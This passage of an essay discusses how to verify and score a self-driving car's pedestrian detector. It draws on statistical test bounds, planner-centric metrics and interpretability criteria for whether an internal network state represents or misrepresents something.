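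If each person stays in view for five seconds, ten frames a second yield 50 frames per person, so 30,000 frames cover only 600 encounters. The bound is then 3/600, or 1 in 200. Because frames of the same person are not separate encounters, it is also risky to work out the miss rate per encounter from single frames. A detector that misses people in 10% of frames would miss five frames in a row only once in 100,000 encounters if the misses were independent. But if one person in a hundred wears clothes that hide them from the detector in every frame, it will fail in at least one encounter in a hundred.

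The content of PED matters most to a tester when choosing which encounters to sample. A sample without scooter riders gives no bound for them, which is a gap only if the flag is supposed to cover them. To get the same bound separately for children, wheelchair users and scooter riders, the team needs 30,000 encounters with each group.

A test also becomes weaker evidence if engineers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions, each of which misses 1 person in 10,000 on average. Each has a 5% chance of a flawless result, so if their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

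Zheng and colleagues point out that a statistical guarantee must keep its assumptions about the inputs when engineers combine it with guarantees for other components. A bound established on lit streets still applies only to lit streets when engineers use it in a proof about the whole car. They add that a team that updates a learned component may not have to verify the complete system again if the new version meets the same contract. For PED, the team would still have to repeat the encounters and check whether anyone had changed the labels.

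Simulation can supply encounters more easily. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) model a whole system, including the errors of a detector whose workings they treat as unknown, in a form that a computer can check exhaustively. The models give the probability of each next step as a range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. They are provably conservative, which means that their estimates of the danger may be too high but should not be too low. The researchers tested the method on automatic braking, using both an artificial detector and a real one, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA.

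### Specifying the car instead of the concept

The idea of starting from what the car needs is not new. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, considered it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. The requirement on the whole car is much easier to write:

always (car moving ⇒ distance to any object > Δ)

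The formula contains neither pixels nor the word "pedestrian". But a large system has to be verified in parts, and the formula doesn't specify what the detector must do. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from requirements of this kind, but they treated these as a guide to where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

They also proposed describing scenes by their meaningful properties, such as who is present and where, and turning each description into an image. One can then require that similar scenes get similar outputs, which rules out a detector that detects a woman at 14 metres but not at 14.2. But a detector that never raises PED also meets this requirement, so someone still has to specify the right output for at least some scenes.

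*Generate and Verify* puts a decoder network in front of the perception network. The decoder turns a description of a scene into an image, and the perception network estimates something about the scene from that image. A verification tool then checks the two networks together over a whole range of descriptions, such as every distance from 10 to 20 metres. If it can't prove that the estimates are correct, it generally returns a description for which the estimate is wrong, and the decoder can generate the image that caused the failure. *CAMUS* likewise aims to cover every case that a simulator could generate, whereas a statistical test covers only the cases that someone ran. In both papers, though, the proof applies only to generated images, and a real street may contain something that the decoder or simulator cannot generate.

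*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might supply reference networks for others to verify against. That would help manufacturers agree on which outputs count as misdetections, though the reference network might itself respond to posters.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Ordinary accuracy scores count a missed car at the far end of the street as heavily as a missed car just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change what a planner would do. They trained a planner on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 labelled driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds. They then gave it the true objects *o*\* in a scene, followed by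 the objects *o* that the detector reported, and compared the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D_KL(*p*(*x* | *o*\*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *o*))

Here *x* is the car's position at a future moment, and the sum is over those moments. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. A perfect detector therefore scores zero, and so does one that misses only objects that don't affect the plan.

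As a simplified example, suppose the planner only has to choose between braking and carrying on. With a pedestrian in the path, it gives braking a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that falls to 0.1. The divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

If the detector misses someone in a car park behind a fence, the probabilities stay the same and the divergence is zero.

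Philion and colleagues found that missed vehicles raised the PKL score more when they were close or fast, although nobody had designed it to do that. When they built scenes in which PKL and standard scores disagreed, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. But PKL measures how much an error changes the plan, whether or not the change is harmful. If the detector raises PED for the poster at the bus shelter, the probability of braking in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the divergence is again 1.76, so braking for a poster scores as badly as driving on towards a person.

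Later work tries to measure danger more directly. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each error by how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision. A simple measure of this kind is the deceleration needed to stop, *v*²/2*d*. At 15 m/s, a car that starts braking 22.5 metres from a person needs 5 m/s². If a late detection delays braking until 14 metres, the car needs 8 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² assumed for the car at the bus shelter. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates "safe" from "unsafe" errors and scores only objects that are in view and matter to the plan. It also compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, which makes sense because a box can be nearly centred on an object while one corner sticks out into the car's lane. *EPSM* (2025) scores the detection of objects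 and lanes together, since a car that locates a pedestrian correctly can still treat her as out of its path if it has misplaced the lane.

Scores that use a planner depend on which planner it is. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that results are comparable only if they come from the same planner, so engineers should first verify that they do. A use-based theorist would expect something similar, having argued that one detector's outputs can mean different things in two cars. The detection errors given to the planner also have to be realistic. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave two published planners the true objects, the reports of a low-compute detector and the reports of a fuller one, for 1,440 recorded moments of driving. The fuller detector's recall was 0.12 higher. A statistical imitation of the detectors' errors, based on a different dataset, had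 predicted a gap of 0.34, which would have overstated how much the choice of detector mattered to the planners.

These scores measure the consequences of an error, which is different from whether the output was false. The report that misses someone behind the fence may be false and have no consequences. But PKL handles lucky errors better than a count of collisions does. If the car brakes for the poster and so avoids hitting a child hidden behind the shelter, PKL still penalises the detector, because it compares the plan with the one the planner would have made given the objects actually in view.

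### Whether engineers need the theory

Engineers can arrive at most of these requirements without teleosemantics. They work out what the planner needs from the detector, test whether the detector delivers it, and weight its errors by their effects. They could do all this with PED renamed X17, and without deciding whether it represents anything. They do seem to rely on functions, since "what the planner needs" describes what the detector is for. This shows that the theory fits good practice, but it doesn't show that the theory improves it.

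The theory is more useful for cases a contract doesn't cover. If the detector flags a delivery robot with arms and legs, and the contract mentions only people and vehicles, the engineers' reasons for training and choosing the detector are the best available guide to scoring the output. The theory also gives a reason to keep training records, which careful engineers do anyway, since only those records show whether a team excluded posters by choice or never thought of them. The largest gap is inside the network, where most states have no contract or stated purpose.

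### Testing what an internal state represents

In a car with an end-to-end system, the dashboard's PED flag may be a poor guide to what the controls depend on, so a verifier might want to know what an internal state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who study the insides of networks use the word "feature" both for a *vehicle*, the pattern of activity that represents something, and for its content, which is what the pattern represents. A probe can locate a vehicle without establishing its content.

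Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

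Harding developed these criteria for language models, but a self-driving car's network has the same set-up. An upstream part of the network turns an image into a list of numbers *h*, and a downstream part turns *h* into steering and braking.

To test for information, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate classifier that tries to predict the property from *h*. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the information is there. The argument uses entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty. The information that *h* carries about the property *Z* is

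*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

and the probe's average loss is never less than the second term. If half the images contain a pedestrian, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that *h* carries at least 0.8 bits about pedestrians.

A verifier can learn little about errors from information alone. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing glasses that flip the image. At first she reaches left for things on her right. It is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are, yet its states carry as much information as anyone else's. If a mechanic installs a camera that swaps left and right, a probe trained on that car will locate pedestrians correctly even while the car swerves towards them.

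Harding tests whether a system uses information by removing it and observing the effect. The intervention has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. Suppose *h* has two numbers, the first for pedestrians and the second for the position of the lane, and a probe applies the logistic function to twice the first number. For *h* = (3, 1), the function's input is 6 and the probe gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.998. Setting the first number to zero reduces this to 0.5 and leaves the lane number unchanged. If the car then brakes less reliably for people but still follows its lane, it was using the information. If it also drifts out of its lane, the intervention probably damaged something else.

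In a language model, too, removing information about a property suggests that the model was using it only if the resulting errors involve that property. In one of Harding's examples, a model predicts the verb after "the man with the children". If removing information about grammatical number moves the model from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to an even split, this suggests that it was using that information. A switch to 99% "was" would not suggest this, even though the model would also be doing worse, because the error is in tense rather than number.

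The third test works in the other direction, starting from a failure. If the car doesn't brake for a crouching road worker, the researcher shifts *h* until the probes correctly indicate a pedestrian. With *h* = (−1, 1) the probe gives a probability of only 0.12, and changing the first number to 3 raises it to 0.998. If the car now brakes, the original state misrepresented the road. If it still doesn't brake, the fault is further downstream. An engineer would find this test useful whatever theory of content she accepted, because it shows which part to repair.

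According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), such methods have provided preliminary evidence that language models represent features of syntax. In one study the paper describes, researchers erased information about grammatical number at different layers of the language model BERT and measured how well the model still matched verbs to their subjects.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out one of the three criteria, misrepresentation, arguing that something can qualify as a representation without it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes, because its test for use already checks whether a model's answers get worse as its internal "belief" becomes less accurate. Both papers disagree with Harding mostly about what should count as a representation. A verifier who already knows that the car has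 failed to brake can use the correcting intervention whether or not misrepresentation is required.

Harding's tests won't settle the dispute about the bus shelter on their own. Suppose the network has a single state that responds equally to people and posters. Correcting it to "no pedestrian" would stop the car braking, which looks like evidence that the state misrepresented the poster as a pedestrian. But the same change would make a probe for human figures wrong, and Harding requires such probes to stay almost unchanged, so no change to that state could meet the requirement. The tests also take the task, and what counts as doing it well, as given. Harding stipulates the task to avoid asking whether a network's states could mean anything without people to interpret them. Harding intends the tests to work with different theories of representation, including Millikan's and Neander's, and a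 teleosemantic theorist could use the network's history to choose the task.

### When a more exact description removes the error

The same difficulty appears in a more general form in a paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask when a network carries out a particular algorithm. Their answer is that one must be able to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, so that intervening on either has corresponding effects:

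τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *L* is the network, *H* the algorithm, *i* a change to the network, ω(*i*) the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ the translation from one to the other.

The main example is a puzzle with two shapes and two faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. A simple algorithm checks whether the shapes match, then whether the faces match, and compares the two results. Researchers have found this algorithm in a trained network, but its variables did not correspond to sets of neurons until the researchers rotated the space of the network's activity.

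Suppose a network enters the state it normally enters for matching faces when shown one pair of different faces, and so gives the wrong answer. It misrepresented the faces if we describe it with the simpler algorithm, which has no exception for that pair. A second algorithm adds the exception and is otherwise the same. It describes the network perfectly, and according to it the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an intermediate state can misrepresent something only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm.

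This is the disjunction problem again. "Brake if there is a pedestrian" describes the car at the bus shelter less accurately than "brake if there is a pedestrian or a poster of one". Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do next, or that the larger system may treat the exception as an error and correct it, as in Buckner's theory. Simplicity helps with the odd pair of faces but less with the poster, because "brake if there is a human shape" is just as simple as the algorithm about pedestrians and fits the car better. If engineers chose the detector for finding people and counted its responses to posters as failures, its function gives another reason to prefer "pedestrian".

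Geiger and colleagues also discuss a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if one may match variables to the network in any way, any network that performs a task and meets a few mild conditions implements any algorithm for it. So finding a match for "brake if there is a pedestrian" means little by itself. Researchers usually allow only simple matches, such as rotations. A verifier can also check whether the match predicts anything new. For example, they could locate a pedestrian variable using daytime images, then use it to predict which people the car will brake for at dusk.

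### Selection in training or failed predictions

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that much research on the insides of neural networks overlooks the possibility of error. The paper is a dialogue, and its two speakers imagine a network with a state that represents horses but also becomes active when the network is given a picture of a cow at night. Researchers who look for a state that is active if and only if a horse is present will miss this one. If they do find it, they may conclude that it represents "a horse or a cow at night", when it represents horses and is sometimes wrong.

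A verifier can't distinguish these two possibilities from correlations in the finished network, so John and Steve propose looking at what training selected the state for. John isn't sure this is the right solution, but thinks it at least addresses the problem. A verifier might retrain the network without some of the images and see whether the state still forms. If removing pictures of pavements disrupts the state more than removing pictures of people, the state is probably a shortcut feature.

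One commenter objects that past selection may not determine whether a state is wrong either. If no cow at night appeared in training, then training never selected against responding to one. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead, and counting the state as wrong about the cow if the response will be corrected. Another commenter points out that the tool used to find a state can produce an apparent error. A state may seem to confuse raccoons with cats only because the tool located it imprecisely, while the network's real cat detector tells them apart.

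A third commenter thinks bad predictions are enough to define error, without functions. If the state leads to a prediction that a torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white spots, then "a horse or a cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means. If it leads to a confident prediction of a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, then the state was wrong. The commenter also wants to count mistaking a comet for a star as an error, even if telling them apart never mattered to anyone's survival.

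This reply is attractive for a verifier because a car can compare predictions with what happens next without consulting its training history. If the planner predicts that the woman in the winter coat will walk at 1.5 m/s and she hasn't moved a minute later, something was wrong. But the prediction belongs to the planner, and a detector that only raises a flag predicts nothing, so the reply makes the flag's content depend on its consumer. It also gives the wrong answer when a real woman stands still at the bus stop, because PED was true even though the prediction that she would walk was false.
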